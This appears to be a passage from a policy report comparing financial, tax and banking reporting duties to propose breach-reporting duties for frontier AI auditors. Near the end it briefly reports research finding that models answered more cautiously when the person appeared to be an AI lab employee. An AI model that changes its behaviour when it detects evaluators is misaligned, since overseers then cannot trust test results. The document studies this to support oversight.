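*Auditors' obligations to report to the FCA* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that the word "may" means an auditor needs only a reasonable belief that a breach might have occurred, not proof. The duty continues after the auditor's appointment ends, so a company cannot remove it by changing auditors. ICAEW issued this reminder after the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the regulators, had for the first time sanctioned an audit firm for failing to report.

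The regulations set no deadline. Parliament has passed a law to revoke them as part of a wider rewrite of financial rules, but ICAEW was still telling auditors to follow them in November 2024.

Since 2014, an auditor who reports a bank or investment firm must normally tell the firm's management at the same time. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows an exception for "compelling reasons", which would presumably include evidence that the managers were responsible. Section 343 of the act also extends the duty to report to relevant information that the firm's auditor learns while auditing its parent, subsidiary or sister company. A similar clause would be useful for AI developers that belong to larger groups, where one company may train a model and another may hold the deployment logs.

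A British-style duty covers past breaches, so the five-week lapse could still be reportable even though the developer had fixed the monitoring. The auditor would have to judge whether the lapse might matter to the attorney general in deciding whether to take action. That would be hard to judge, because the attorney general has not yet enforced the law or explained which breaches are serious.

The European Union also responded to BCCI with a directive, which the 2001 regulations partly implemented. The EU's broadest rule today is Article 12 of Regulation 537/2014, which covers the auditors of *public-interest entities*, including listed companies, banks and insurers. These auditors must promptly tell the company's supervisor about anything they learn that may lead to a material breach of the rules governing its authorisation or activities, a material threat to its survival, or a refusal to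 give a clean audit opinion. A member state can have the reports sent to the auditors' own regulator instead. The regulation also makes supervisors and the auditors of banks and insurers jointly responsible for maintaining an "effective dialogue". The Bank of England and Price Waterhouse would each have had more reason to check what the other knew if they had been under this obligation in 1990.

### South Africa: the regulator hears first

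South African auditors report to a regulator before they discuss the matter with the company. Under section 45 of the *Auditing Profession Act* (2005), they report to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), which supervises auditors, not the companies they audit.

The duty covers a "reportable irregularity", which is an unlawful act or omission by someone responsible for managing the company. It counts only if it is fraud or theft, causes or is likely to cause material financial loss to the company or to people such as its investors and creditors, or materially breaches the manager's duty of loyalty and care to the company or those people. An auditor who has reason to believe one has occurred must send IRBA a written report "without delay".

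Within three days of sending its first report to South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), the auditor must notify the company's board and enclose a copy. Within 30 days of the first report, the auditor must also discuss the matter with the board, hear its response and send IRBA a second report. This must give one of three opinions: that there was no reportable irregularity, that the irregularity has stopped and the company has taken adequate steps to prevent or recover any loss, or that the irregularity is continuing. If it is continuing, IRBA must pass the details to the regulator responsible for the company.

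The second report would suit AI well, because people often disagree about what a commitment means, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Under section 10A, an auditor would have to settle such a dispute with the company before anyone in government heard about it. Under a South African design, the auditor could report its concern immediately, examine OpenAI's evidence and withdraw the accusation within 30 days if the evidence was good.

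In the five-week case, an AI version of section 45 would put the lapse on record even though the monitoring now works. The auditor would state in the second report that the breach had ended. IRBA's counterpart would not have to tell the attorney general, so a legislature that wanted the attorney general to know about repaired breaches would have to require that notice.

South Africa also limits the company's ability to retaliate. Under a 2021 amendment, the company cannot remove an auditor who has reported an irregularity until the auditor has completed the second stage. Illinois's audit clause has no similar rule.

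An auditor that fails to report an irregularity may be liable to shareholders, creditors and others, and commits a criminal offence under section 52 of the *Auditing Profession Act, 2005*, as reproduced by acts.co.za. It is also hard for the company to keep a report entirely from the public. Even if the company has corrected the irregularity, the auditor cannot give an unqualified opinion on the accounts unless it has since satisfied itself that no irregularity took place.

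South Africa also differs from Britain in requiring the auditor to take account of information from any source. The British duty covers matters that an auditor learns of "in his capacity as auditor". In the 1994 debate, Eatwell asked whether that included matters learned through tax advice, consultancy and work for other clients. Henley answered that auditors need not report confidential information from the firm's work for another client, though he expected them to make further inquiries.

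The choice of wording would matter for AI, because the same organisation may audit a developer's compliance and test its models under a separate contract. If the testers found that a model had crossed a threshold in the framework, the South African wording would require the auditor to consider that result. Under the British wording, the auditor could argue that it had learned of the result in another capacity.

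Maroun and Atkins (2014), in *Section 45 of the Auditing Profession Act*, used detailed interviews to study how South Africa's duty works in practice. They concluded that it may improve audit quality and give outsiders more information, but that it had limitations where auditors applied it legalistically. Interviews can show how people experience a duty, but they are weaker evidence of whether it makes companies break the law less often.

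### India: a money threshold

India's Companies Act requires auditors to report large frauds to the government and small ones to the company's own directors. Section 143(12) and the Gazette of India's *Companies (Audit and Auditors) Amendment Rules, 2015* set the threshold at one crore (10 million) rupees, about $150,000 at the time.

If an auditor has reason to believe that officers or employees have defrauded the company of at least that amount, it must tell the board or audit committee within two days of learning of the fraud and ask for a reply within 45 days. The auditor then has 15 days from receiving the reply to send it to the government with its report and comments. If the directors do not reply, the auditor sends the report with a note that it received no reply. The government may therefore wait about two months from the auditor's discovery of the fraud, whereas in Illinois the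 delay runs from delivery of an annual report.

For a smaller fraud, the auditor must still tell the board or audit committee within two days, but it does not write to the government. The directors must describe the fraud in their annual report to shareholders, including the approximate amount and what they have done about it. They must name the parties involved only if they have taken no remedial action.

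India's earlier rule, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 13 in The Companies (Audit and Auditors) Rules, 2014* (2014), required auditors to report fraud by officers or employees to the government within 60 days, whatever the amount. The government introduced the threshold less than two years later. The new rule applies the threshold to each fraud individually, so auditors would report ten separate frauds of nine million rupees each only to the directors.

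An AI law could use the same two channels. The auditor would report serious breaches to the state and minor ones to the board, and the developer would have to publish a list of the minor ones with the repairs it had made. The public would then have a record of the five-week lapse without the attorney general having to deal with it. But safety breaches can't be measured in a common unit like the rupee. Repeated small breaches may also reveal more about a developer than one large one, so an AI threshold would need some way of adding them up.

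India's practice of consulting the directors first is less suitable. The ICSI, the professional body for Indian company secretaries, explains that the duty is limited to fraud by a company's officers or employees. The rules also specify that the fraud must be against the company, so the directors usually learn that someone has stolen from the company and have good reason to investigate. An AI developer that breaks its safety framework is itself the wrongdoer, and may have saved time or money as a result. Its board could use 45 days to repair the damage, but also to prepare a defence or revise the framework.

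Two other features are worth copying. India applies the same rule to *secretarial auditors*, whose work is closer to an AI compliance audit because they check whether companies comply with corporate law. According to AZB & Partners (2024), an Indian law firm, the auditor's published report must also state whether the auditor has reported a fraud to the government. If AI audits included a similar statement, readers would know whether a report existed, even if its contents were secret.

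The table compares the duties on timing and on the treatment of problems that the company has already fixed.

| Duty | Who hears first | When the authority hears | Can the company avoid a report by fixing the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 10A | Management, then the board | Within two business days of the auditor's report to the board, with no fixed deadline before that | Yes, if it acts in time |
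| UK, sections 342 and 343 | The regulator, normally at the same time as management for banks and investment firms | The regulations set no deadline | No, if the past breach may still matter to the regulator |
| South Africa, section 45 | The auditors' regulator | Without delay | No, but the company's own regulator may not hear |
| India, frauds of one crore rupees or more | The board or audit committee | Within about two months of discovery | No |
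| India, smaller frauds | The board or audit committee | The auditor does not report to it | The directors must still disclose the fraud to shareholders |
| EU, Article 12 | The company's supervisor or the auditors' regulator | Promptly | The article does not say |

### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

These duties are part of a system that took decades to build, and little of that system exists for AI auditors. Copying the wording of a financial statute alone would not reproduce its effects.

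Financial auditors have settled standards. Section 10A requires them to investigate illegal acts "in accordance with generally accepted auditing standards", and one of its tests is whether a problem would justify departing from a standard report. South Africa's regulator also prescribes auditing standards. If an auditor is accused of missing something, both it and the regulator can check its work against the usual procedures. AI auditors have no common standards yet, so two of them might sample different logs, apply different tests and reach opposite conclusions without either having clearly done a bad job. Even California's IVOs will work to standards that they propose themselves. Until there are common standards, it will be easier to punish an AI auditor for hiding a breach it had found than for failing to find one.

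Auditors can also lose their licence. IRBA must inspect the auditors of public companies at least every three years, and it can read their working papers even if these contain a client's secrets. An auditor who recorded evidence of fraud but didn't report it could expect an inspector to find it. In the United States, section 10A bars audit firms from selling audit clients many other services, such as bookkeeping and valuations, and requires the lead partner to step aside after five years. California's planned register of AI auditors will not by itself let the state see what is in their files.

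Financial regulators can do more with a report than officials overseeing AI developers in California can. The British regulations use a breach's possible effect on a firm's authorisation as a test for reporting, because a bank cannot operate without authorisation. In California, a developer does not need the state's permission to train or release a frontier model, and the main sanction for breaking a framework is a fine. The expected response affects what an auditor should report and how quickly. A report made while a dangerous activity is still going on is more useful to a supervisor that can stop it than to an official who can only seek a penalty afterwards.

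A financial auditor mainly checks whether the accounts are accurate and usually comes across other kinds of lawbreaking by accident, whereas a compliance auditor of an AI developer is there to look for broken commitments. Nearly everything the compliance auditor finds could be reportable, so a loosely worded reporting threshold that produces a manageable number of reports in finance could produce far too many in AI.

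AI developers write the rules that auditors judge them against, and this is the hardest difference from financial auditing to remove. A developer can loosen its safety framework, and a strict reporting duty gives it another reason to do so. None of the financial statutes had to deal with this problem, because their reporting triggers rest on laws that companies cannot change. A bank, for example, cannot loosen the law on capital when its auditor finds a shortfall.

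Section 10A's definition of an illegal act would also exclude the breach of a promise that no statute requires the developer to keep, such as one made in a press release or a voluntary accord, though it would cover the breach of a framework that SB 53 makes binding. A drafter who wants auditors to report breaches of voluntary promises has to name those promises in the provision that triggers the duty to report.

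Even when a framework has legal force, the auditor has to know which version applied. An auditor might find that a team ignored the published framework, and management might reply that the company had changed the rule three weeks earlier and was still within the 30 days SB 53 allows for posting the new text. A reporting duty could prevent that argument by requiring auditors to judge conduct against the version that was public at the time, and to report any later change that would have excused a breach they found.

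## How tax advisers and banks are made to report

Tax advisers and banks must report on less evidence of wrongdoing than financial auditors, who generally report when they believe that a company may have broken a rule. An adviser must report a client's arrangement if it has a feature on an official list, even if the arrangement is legal, and a bank must report a transaction that it finds suspicious. Authorities get information earlier this way, but they also get many reports of little use.

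### Tax schemes in Britain and the United States

Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules mainly bind the promoter, the person who designs or markets a scheme. The promoter must report a scheme within five days of making it available or implementing it, according to *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, guidance from HMRC, the British tax authority.

A promoter must report a scheme that has a listed feature, called a *hallmark*, even if nobody has found any wrongdoing. Many hallmarks are hypothetical tests. According to *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*, a British government paper, they depend on whether a promoter could charge a premium fee for the scheme and what an informed observer would conclude from looking at it. So a promoter can't avoid reporting just by charging an ordinary fee.

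HMRC then gives the scheme a reference number, and anyone using the scheme has to tell HMRC, so one promoter's report can lead HMRC to many taxpayers. Since March 2026, HMRC has also been able to penalise people directly for failing to disclose, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reported.

In the United States, section 6111 of the Internal Revenue Code requires a *material advisor* to file a return describing any "reportable transaction" and its expected tax benefits. The regulation reproduced in Tax Notes' *Disclosure of reportable transactions* defines a material advisor as someone who gives material help or advice on activities such as organising, selling, insuring or carrying out such a transaction, and who earns more than a threshold amount from it. PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §6111* gives the threshold as $50,000 if individuals receive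 most of the tax benefits and $250,000 otherwise.

Section 6112 makes material advisors keep lists of the people they advised, even when they do not have to file a return. An AI statute could similarly require auditors to record which clients rely on a particular testing method. If an authority found the method defective at one developer, it could then ask the auditor about the others.

### One arrangement under DAC6

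The European Union's version is *Council Directive (EU) 2018/822* (2018), usually called DAC6, which covers cross-border arrangements. As a European Parliament summary explains, the directive lists features that strongly indicate avoidance. It does not try to define aggressive tax planning, because tax schemes change constantly.

Suppose an accounting firm in Paris designs a plan for a French clothing company to borrow €200 million at 5% interest from a sister company in a country with no corporate tax. If the clothing company can deduct all €10 million of annual interest from its French profits, which France taxes at 25%, it will save €2.5 million in tax a year.

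The accounting firm is an *intermediary* because it designed the arrangement. A law firm that drafts the loan agreement is also an intermediary if it knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, that it is helping with a reportable arrangement. Each must file a report unless it can prove that the other has already filed the same information. If the clothing company had designed the plan itself, with no outside help, it would have to file.

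The relevant hallmark, C1(b)(i) in the directive's annex (*Annex IV Hallmarks*), covers deductible cross-border payments between associated companies when the recipient's country charges no or almost no corporate tax. The European Commission (2018) gives nearly the same case as an example.

This hallmark counts only if the arrangement also meets the *main benefit test*, which means that a tax advantage is the main benefit, or one of the main benefits, that a person could reasonably expect from it. The sister company's zero tax rate is not enough on its own to meet the test. But if the clothing company already has plenty of cash and the accounting firm sold the plan on its tax saving, the arrangement meets it. The result would be less clear if the company needed the money for a factory and a bank would have charged the same interest. Some other hallmarks, such as claiming depreciation on the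 same asset in two countries, do not depend on the test.

The accounting firm has 30 days to report, starting at the earliest of three points: the day after the arrangement becomes available to the client, the day after it is ready to implement, or the first step in implementing it. If the firm hands over a finished plan on 1 March, the period starts on 2 March and the firm must file by 31 March, even if the client does not sign the loan agreement until April. The law firm's 30 days start the day after it gives its help.

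The report names the parties, identifies the hallmark, gives the arrangement's value and summarises the arrangement without revealing trade secrets. The French tax authority shares the report with other member states. If the authority does nothing, the clothing company can't treat that as approval.

The accounting firm only has to recognise the payment and judge how much the tax saving matters. It never has to decide whether its client has done anything wrong, and it can truthfully tell the client that the report is not an accusation. By contrast, a US auditor acting under section 10A has to decide whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred, and a British auditor has to believe that there may have been a breach.

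### Hallmarks for AI developers

An AI statute could also list features that an auditor must report. The three below are illustrations, and the numbers of days in them are arbitrary:

- The developer released a model, or began using it heavily in-house, before completing a test or installing a safeguard that its safety framework lists for such a model.
- The developer loosened a threshold in its framework within 60 days of a test in which a model reached that threshold.
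- The developer failed to hand over records within the audit's scope within 14 days of the auditor's request.

The first hallmark would cover the five-week monitoring lapse, and the auditor would not have to decide whether the gap was serious or excusable.

Reporting the hallmark rather than a breach could also have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor would not have had to take a side on what OpenAI's framework required. The auditor could have stated that OpenAI had released a High-level model without the disputed safeguards against deception, and attached OpenAI's explanation and proxy test results for the attorney general to assess.

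A developer that loosens its framework before releasing a model may never break the framework, so a duty to report only breaches could miss the change. Under the second hallmark, the auditor would still have to report the timing of the change, and the developer could explain it.

Hallmarks have two serious weaknesses. The first is that people can design around them. HMRC's *Finding avoidance* says that staff may come across avoidance that promoters have "quite correctly" not disclosed, because it matches no hallmark. AI developers could likewise learn to avoid the listed features. DAC6 requires the Commission and member states to review the hallmarks every two years, but an AI list would probably need revising more often.

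Broad hallmarks also produce too many reports. DAC6's category A covers arrangements with confidentiality conditions, fees that depend on the tax saved, or standardised documents. In June 2026 the Commission proposed deleting the category. Mondaq's *The Recast Directive On Administrative Cooperation* says that these hallmarks had done little to tackle avoidance but caused "defensive reporting" of standard commercial transactions. The European Commission (2026) expects dropping reports of limited value to cut the number of reports by 35% and save businesses €40 million a year.

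The Commission's proposal would also exempt about 3,000 multinational groups that already face a 15% minimum tax. Intermediaries would have 90 days to report instead of 30, starting only when the client takes the first step in implementing the arrangement. All 27 member states would have to agree. Mondaq's *The DAC Recast* described the Irish presidency's aim of a deal by the end of 2026 as ambitious.

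An AI rule could easily repeat the mistake of category A. Developers and assessors normally sign confidential contracts, so a hallmark for any audit with a confidentiality clause would make nearly every audit reportable. A filter like the main benefit test could remove some harmless cases, but it would require the judgement that hallmarks are supposed to avoid. Businesses told the Commission they wanted clearer guidance on the test because they found it very complex.

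The timing of tax reports would be harder to copy, because a tax adviser helps to create an arrangement and can report it before the client carries it out, whereas an annual auditor may not see a missing safeguard until months after release. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer during the year, could report much sooner. A statute could also require the developer to report its own hallmarks, as a taxpayer must under DAC6 when it has no intermediary, and require the auditor to check that it did.

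### Lawyers' secrecy before the EU's Court of Justice

DAC6 lets member states excuse an intermediary from filing if a report would breach *legal professional privilege*, the rule that protects a lawyer's communications with clients. As first written, DAC6 required the excused lawyer to notify any other intermediaries of their duty to report. The law firm in the example would have had to notify the accounting firm.

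Belgian bar associations and lawyers challenged this requirement. In December 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for them in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies v Vlaamse Regering* (Case C-694/20). It held that a lawyer could not be made to notify an intermediary who was not the lawyer's client, because doing so would reveal that the client had consulted the lawyer. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the ruling protects legal advice generally, not just advice connected with a client's defence in court.

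The court accepted that preventing tax avoidance was a legitimate aim but found the notification unnecessary. According to PwC's *ECJ reporting and notification obligations of lawyers as intermediaries*, the court reasoned that every intermediary already has its own duty to report, which the directive sets out clearly, and can't claim to be unaware of it. The accounting firm would have to file whether or not the law firm contacted it.

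The ruling left the rest of DAC6 in place, and a second Belgian case, C-623/22, challenged much more of it. Organisations of lawyers and tax consultants argued that the directive covered too many taxes, used terms that were too vague, and intruded on private life. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected these arguments in July 2024. According to its press release, *Combating aggressive tax planning* (2024), the duty to report is a proportionate and justified interference with the right to private life.

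The court also limited its 2022 ruling to lawyers who practise under the professional titles listed in an EU directive on lawyers, such as *avocat* in France. Other professionals cannot rely on the ruling, even if national law lets them represent clients in court. The court made this distinction because lawyers have a special position in the justice system.

An AI auditor therefore almost certainly could not claim the same protection in the EU. It does not represent developers in court, and the court refused the protection even to some professionals who do. Auditors may have other duties of secrecy, but these rulings do not exempt them from reporting.

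A developer might hire a law firm to conduct its audit, then claim the protection by arguing that the findings were legal advice. A statute could prevent this by requiring the auditor to be independent of the developer's lawyers and stating that the compulsory audit is not legal advice. The developer could still ask its lawyers in confidence whether it had broken its framework. The 2022 ruling is also a reason to place the duty directly on each auditor, since a rule that made one adviser alert another would be harder to justify.

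### Banks' reports of suspicion

Banks in the United States file two main kinds of report on possible money laundering, which means moving money to hide its criminal origin or to pay for a crime. They must file one kind for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not anything seems wrong. Criminals try to avoid this report by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as "smurfing".

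Since 1996, American banks have therefore also had to file a *suspicious activity report* on transactions they find suspicious, which could include several deposits just under $10,000. US rules generally require a report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it involves laundering or certain other offences. The bank does not have to identify a crime or prove that one took place. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2006) says that the government deliberately left "suspicion" vague so that criminals could not rely on a simple rule to escape notice and banks would have to keep learning how laundering works.

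US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported it, and in Britain an employee who tips off a client can go to prison. These rules are mainly meant to stop the client from moving the money or destroying evidence before investigators arrive. They also prevent the bank from bargaining with the client over what to report.

A general ban on tipping off developers would work badly in AI audits. An auditor who finds that monitoring started late needs to ask the developer why, which reveals the finding. A narrower ban could help when an auditor suspects that staff are falsifying test results or deleting logs, since a warning would give them time to finish.

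### How heavier fines can produce less information

Takáts modelled what happens when a government fines banks for failing to report laundering but never fines them for reporting innocent transactions. In his model, banks respond to heavier fines by sending more reports, but beyond a certain point the government learns less from them.

In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives either a strong or a weak sign of laundering. The sign can be wrong, so even a transaction with a weak sign might be criminal. The bank can report the transaction or stay silent, but it cannot tell the government how strong the sign was. The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether the bank reported. If it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, it fines the bank.

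With a very low fine, the bank saves money by not monitoring. With a moderate fine, it is worthwhile for the bank to monitor and to report only the transactions with strong signs, so the government knows where to look. With a very high fine, the bank also reports the transactions with weak signs. The government then receives a report on everything and knows no more than if it had received none, although the bank has paid for all the monitoring and paperwork.

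The bank starts reporting weak signs when

β × I × F > c

Here β is the chance that a transaction with a weak sign of laundering is actually laundering, I is the chance that the government would uncover laundering in an unreported transaction, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report. The left side is the bank's expected fine if it doesn't report. Even when β is tiny, a large enough F makes it cheaper to report.

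The fine also has to be high enough to make the bank monitor, which requires

α × δ × I × F ≥ m + p × c

Here α is the share of all transactions that are laundering, δ is the chance that monitoring gives the correct sign, m is the cost of monitoring and p is the share of transactions with strong signs. The left side is the expected fine the bank avoids by catching and reporting laundering, and the right side is what it spends to do so. If filing costs too little compared with monitoring, any fine that satisfies this condition also makes the bank report everything.

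Takáts therefore suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so that each bank would still have a reason not to file pointless reports. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more harmful crimes more intensively, which raises I and already gives banks more reason to report. After a serious AI incident, legislators might want both more investigations and heavier penalties for auditors who fail to report. In this model, that combination could make the reports less useful.

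The American data fit the model but do not prove it. Fines by FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. FinCEN warned in 2005 that institutions seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

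Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The counts also include only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out reports that helped convict people of more serious crimes.

A study of Italian banks, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), points the other way. It compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities, with other banks as a control group. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is stronger evidence about cause than the American trends, but it does not refute Takáts. Some of the banks may have been monitoring too little, in which case his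 model also predicts that more pressure would produce better information. Inspectors can also see how carefully a bank works, whereas the fines in the model depend only on whether the bank missed a crime.

Two of Takáts's assumptions fit AI auditors poorly. An auditor can grade each finding in its report and include the evidence, so the authority can separate a serious breach from a doubtful one. The auditor can also keep the logs and notes behind its decision, so an inspector can later judge whether silence was reasonable at the time. A statute that requires graded reports and preserved evidence, and penalises unreasonable silence instead of every missed breach, would give auditors much less reason to report everything.

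## Whether to impose a duty at all

A legislature could adapt any of these models to AI auditors. Whether it should depends on how many breaches officials would learn about only through a duty, and on how much the duty would damage the audits. Experience with existing duties favours a narrow duty combined with other sources of information. A duty alone would probably disappoint, because auditors sometimes overlook or ignore the duties they already have.

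### Why permission may not be enough

A developer pays its auditor and decides whether to hire it again. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted by Jefferson Public Radio in October 2026, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sees a parallel with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

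Financial auditors who expose a client's fraud often lose the client. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year or soon after, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose client committed a fraud they did not expose. Among large companies generally, the rate was about 5%. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more business elsewhere.

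The 50% figure covers only about 16 auditors, and some of them may have resigned. Still, the gap is wide, and an AI auditor has fewer places to find new work. Only 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). An auditor that upset two or three of them could lose much of its market.

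A duty would penalize auditors for staying silent and give them an excuse to offer the client, but they could still lose business by reporting. Section 10A was in force for nearly all the period that Dyck and colleagues studied, so the auditors in their study already had a legal duty to point to in some cases, and many lost the client anyway.

Legislators also need to know how well safety frameworks work. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Voluntary reports would be poor evidence because they would come mostly from auditors that could afford to lose a client.

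### Objections to a duty

The most obvious drawback of a duty to report is that employees may be less candid with auditors. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as a risk of any outside compliance review, and they also cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. An engineer who knows that a remark could reach the attorney general may say nothing or ask for a lawyer.

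A legislature can reply that auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill find only what the developer is willing to show, and that the law can require access to records. In the five-week case, auditors would find the lapse in the deployment logs even if no one mentioned it. This answers only part of the objection, because a law that compels a company to hand over logs can't make its engineers volunteer what they know. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. A statute could make employees less reluctant to talk by letting auditors report a breach without identifying who first mentioned it.

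A reporting duty may also lead developers to write vaguer commitments, adding to the reasons they already have to loosen their frameworks. Developers do have some commercial reason to keep their commitments meaningful. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to reassure customers and rival developers, and a review of a framework that promises almost nothing would not reassure them. But this pressure is probably too weak to rely on, so the objection has considerable force unless the state sets a minimum standard for frameworks, as California's experts recommended in November.

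A developer could also look for a more lenient auditor before any breach comes to light. Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that poorly governed companies choose lower-quality auditors, and that Arthur Andersen did not lose market share before the Enron scandal even though the decline in the quality of its work was known. A reporting duty would not prevent this, and might make careless auditors more attractive. A legislature could stop developers from choosing their auditors, as the Indian state of Gujarat did in an experiment with pollution auditors. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Either reform would be worthwhile even without a reporting duty, and the duty would be much weaker if neither were adopted.

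A harder problem is that, as Krywko reports, no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The tests themselves can also mislead. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person was presented as an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones did not. An auditor relying on such tests could miss a breach or report one that had not happened.

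Auditors can establish many breaches from dates, logs and signed approvals, without relying on contested evaluations of model behaviour. For example, they can use these records to show that monitoring began five weeks after heavy use did. A legislature could require auditors to report these breaches first, and add those that depend on contested evaluations once auditors have agreed on methods.

Another objection, raised by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. The two views are compatible if the quality of the requirement matters more than its existence.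 If a law punishes auditors only for concealing what they found, they have a reason not to look very hard, so the law also needs to specify what they must examine.

Finally, outsiders can leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. This argument applies mainly to audits, rather than to a duty to report. Once an auditor has seen the sensitive material, a short report that a safeguard was missing adds comparatively little risk, as long as it leaves out details an attacker could use.

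### How existing duties have performed

American auditors rarely used section 10A in its early years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) that the SEC had received 29 reports from the start of 1996 to 15 May 2003, only six of them in the first four years. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats.

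In response to the reports, the SEC had taken action against 8 of the 29 companies and was investigating another 10. It closed the remaining 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC or was no longer in business. The reports were few and mostly useful, unlike the flood of useless reports in Takáts's model, probably because an auditor files under section 10A only after the company has failed to act.

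The low count does not show how many required reports auditors failed to file. The accountancy profession told GAO that few reports were necessary because companies usually dealt with illegal acts once auditors raised them. The SEC accepted that explanation in GAO's earlier *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* but gave others too, including auditors' decisions that no report was required. Some of those decisions were probably wrong. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and five of the six settled cases ended in suspensions of one to ten years.

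American companies must notify the SEC when they change auditors and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, so the SEC could use these notices to look for missing reports. It received about 2,800 of them in fiscal 2002, roughly half because Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. Illinois has no such rule for AI developers but could adopt one.

South African auditors must report before the company has a chance to respond. They file about as many reports every two or three weeks as American auditors filed in seven years. The figures below come from IRBA's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) and group the reports by the auditor's conclusion in its second report.

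| Year to March | Reports | Irregularity continuing | Irregularity stopped | No irregularity after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 702 | 411 | 275 | 16 |
| 2023 | 622 | 411 | 202 | 9 |
| 2024 | 636 | 432 | 197 | 6 |

The 2024 total includes one case in which the second report was overdue. Over the three years, auditors concluded that no irregularity had occurred in only 31 of 1,960 cases, which suggests that early reporting need not produce many false accusations. But auditors make this judgement about their own reports and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The figures also do not show how serious the irregularities were or how many went unreported.

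The two countries differ partly because section 10A covers only companies under the SEC's supervision. But a company's opportunity to fix a problem first must also explain some of the difference. If an AI law gave developers the same opportunity, legislators should expect few reports and should not treat a low number as proof that developers were keeping their promises.

The best evidence on whether auditors obey a reporting duty comes from charities in England and Wales. From 1 May 2017, auditors had to tell the regulator, the Charity Commission, whenever they intended to qualify their opinion on a charity's accounts or add certain warnings to it. The Commission also received the opinions with the charities' accounts, so it could check whether auditors had made the required reports.

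The Charity Commission's *Reporting of matters of material significance by auditors* (2018) covers the first six months, when auditors reported on only 28 of the 114 charities they should have reported on. Only six of those reports arrived by the day after the auditor signed the opinion. The ten largest charity audit firms regulated by ICAEW reported in 8 of 20 cases, while other ICAEW auditors reported in 20 of 87. Some reports may have arrived after the Commission stopped counting in December.

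Most of these auditors had put the problem in a signed opinion, so they were not trying to hide it. When the Charity Commission wrote to those responsible for the 86 missing reports, most apologised and filed one. According to the Commission's *Accounts monitoring review*, some had used old checklists or misunderstood when the rule began, and others had thought the problem too minor to report. Two auditors still refused, and the Commission took the first steps towards referring them to their professional body. It also said it would refer auditors without warning in future. IAS Plus' *The Charity Commission publishes a follow up of its review into reporting* (2019) dates the follow-up to around the start of that year.

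The rule was new when these figures were collected, so compliance may have improved since. They still show that auditors can fail to report because they don't know about the duty, as well as because they are afraid to. To address this, the Commission has since checked opinions signed from May 2020 onward for matching reports, according to ACCA, an accountancy body. An AI authority could similarly compare each published audit summary with the breach reports it had received. This check would not catch an auditor that left the breach out of both.

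The Commission also found that it had been requiring some pointless reports. Auditors of a further 38 charities had included a warning that the accounting regulations were out of date, which technically had to be reported even though neither the charity nor the Commission could do anything about it. The UK's charity regulators dropped this requirement within months. An AI authority would need the power to make similar corrections without waiting for a new statute.

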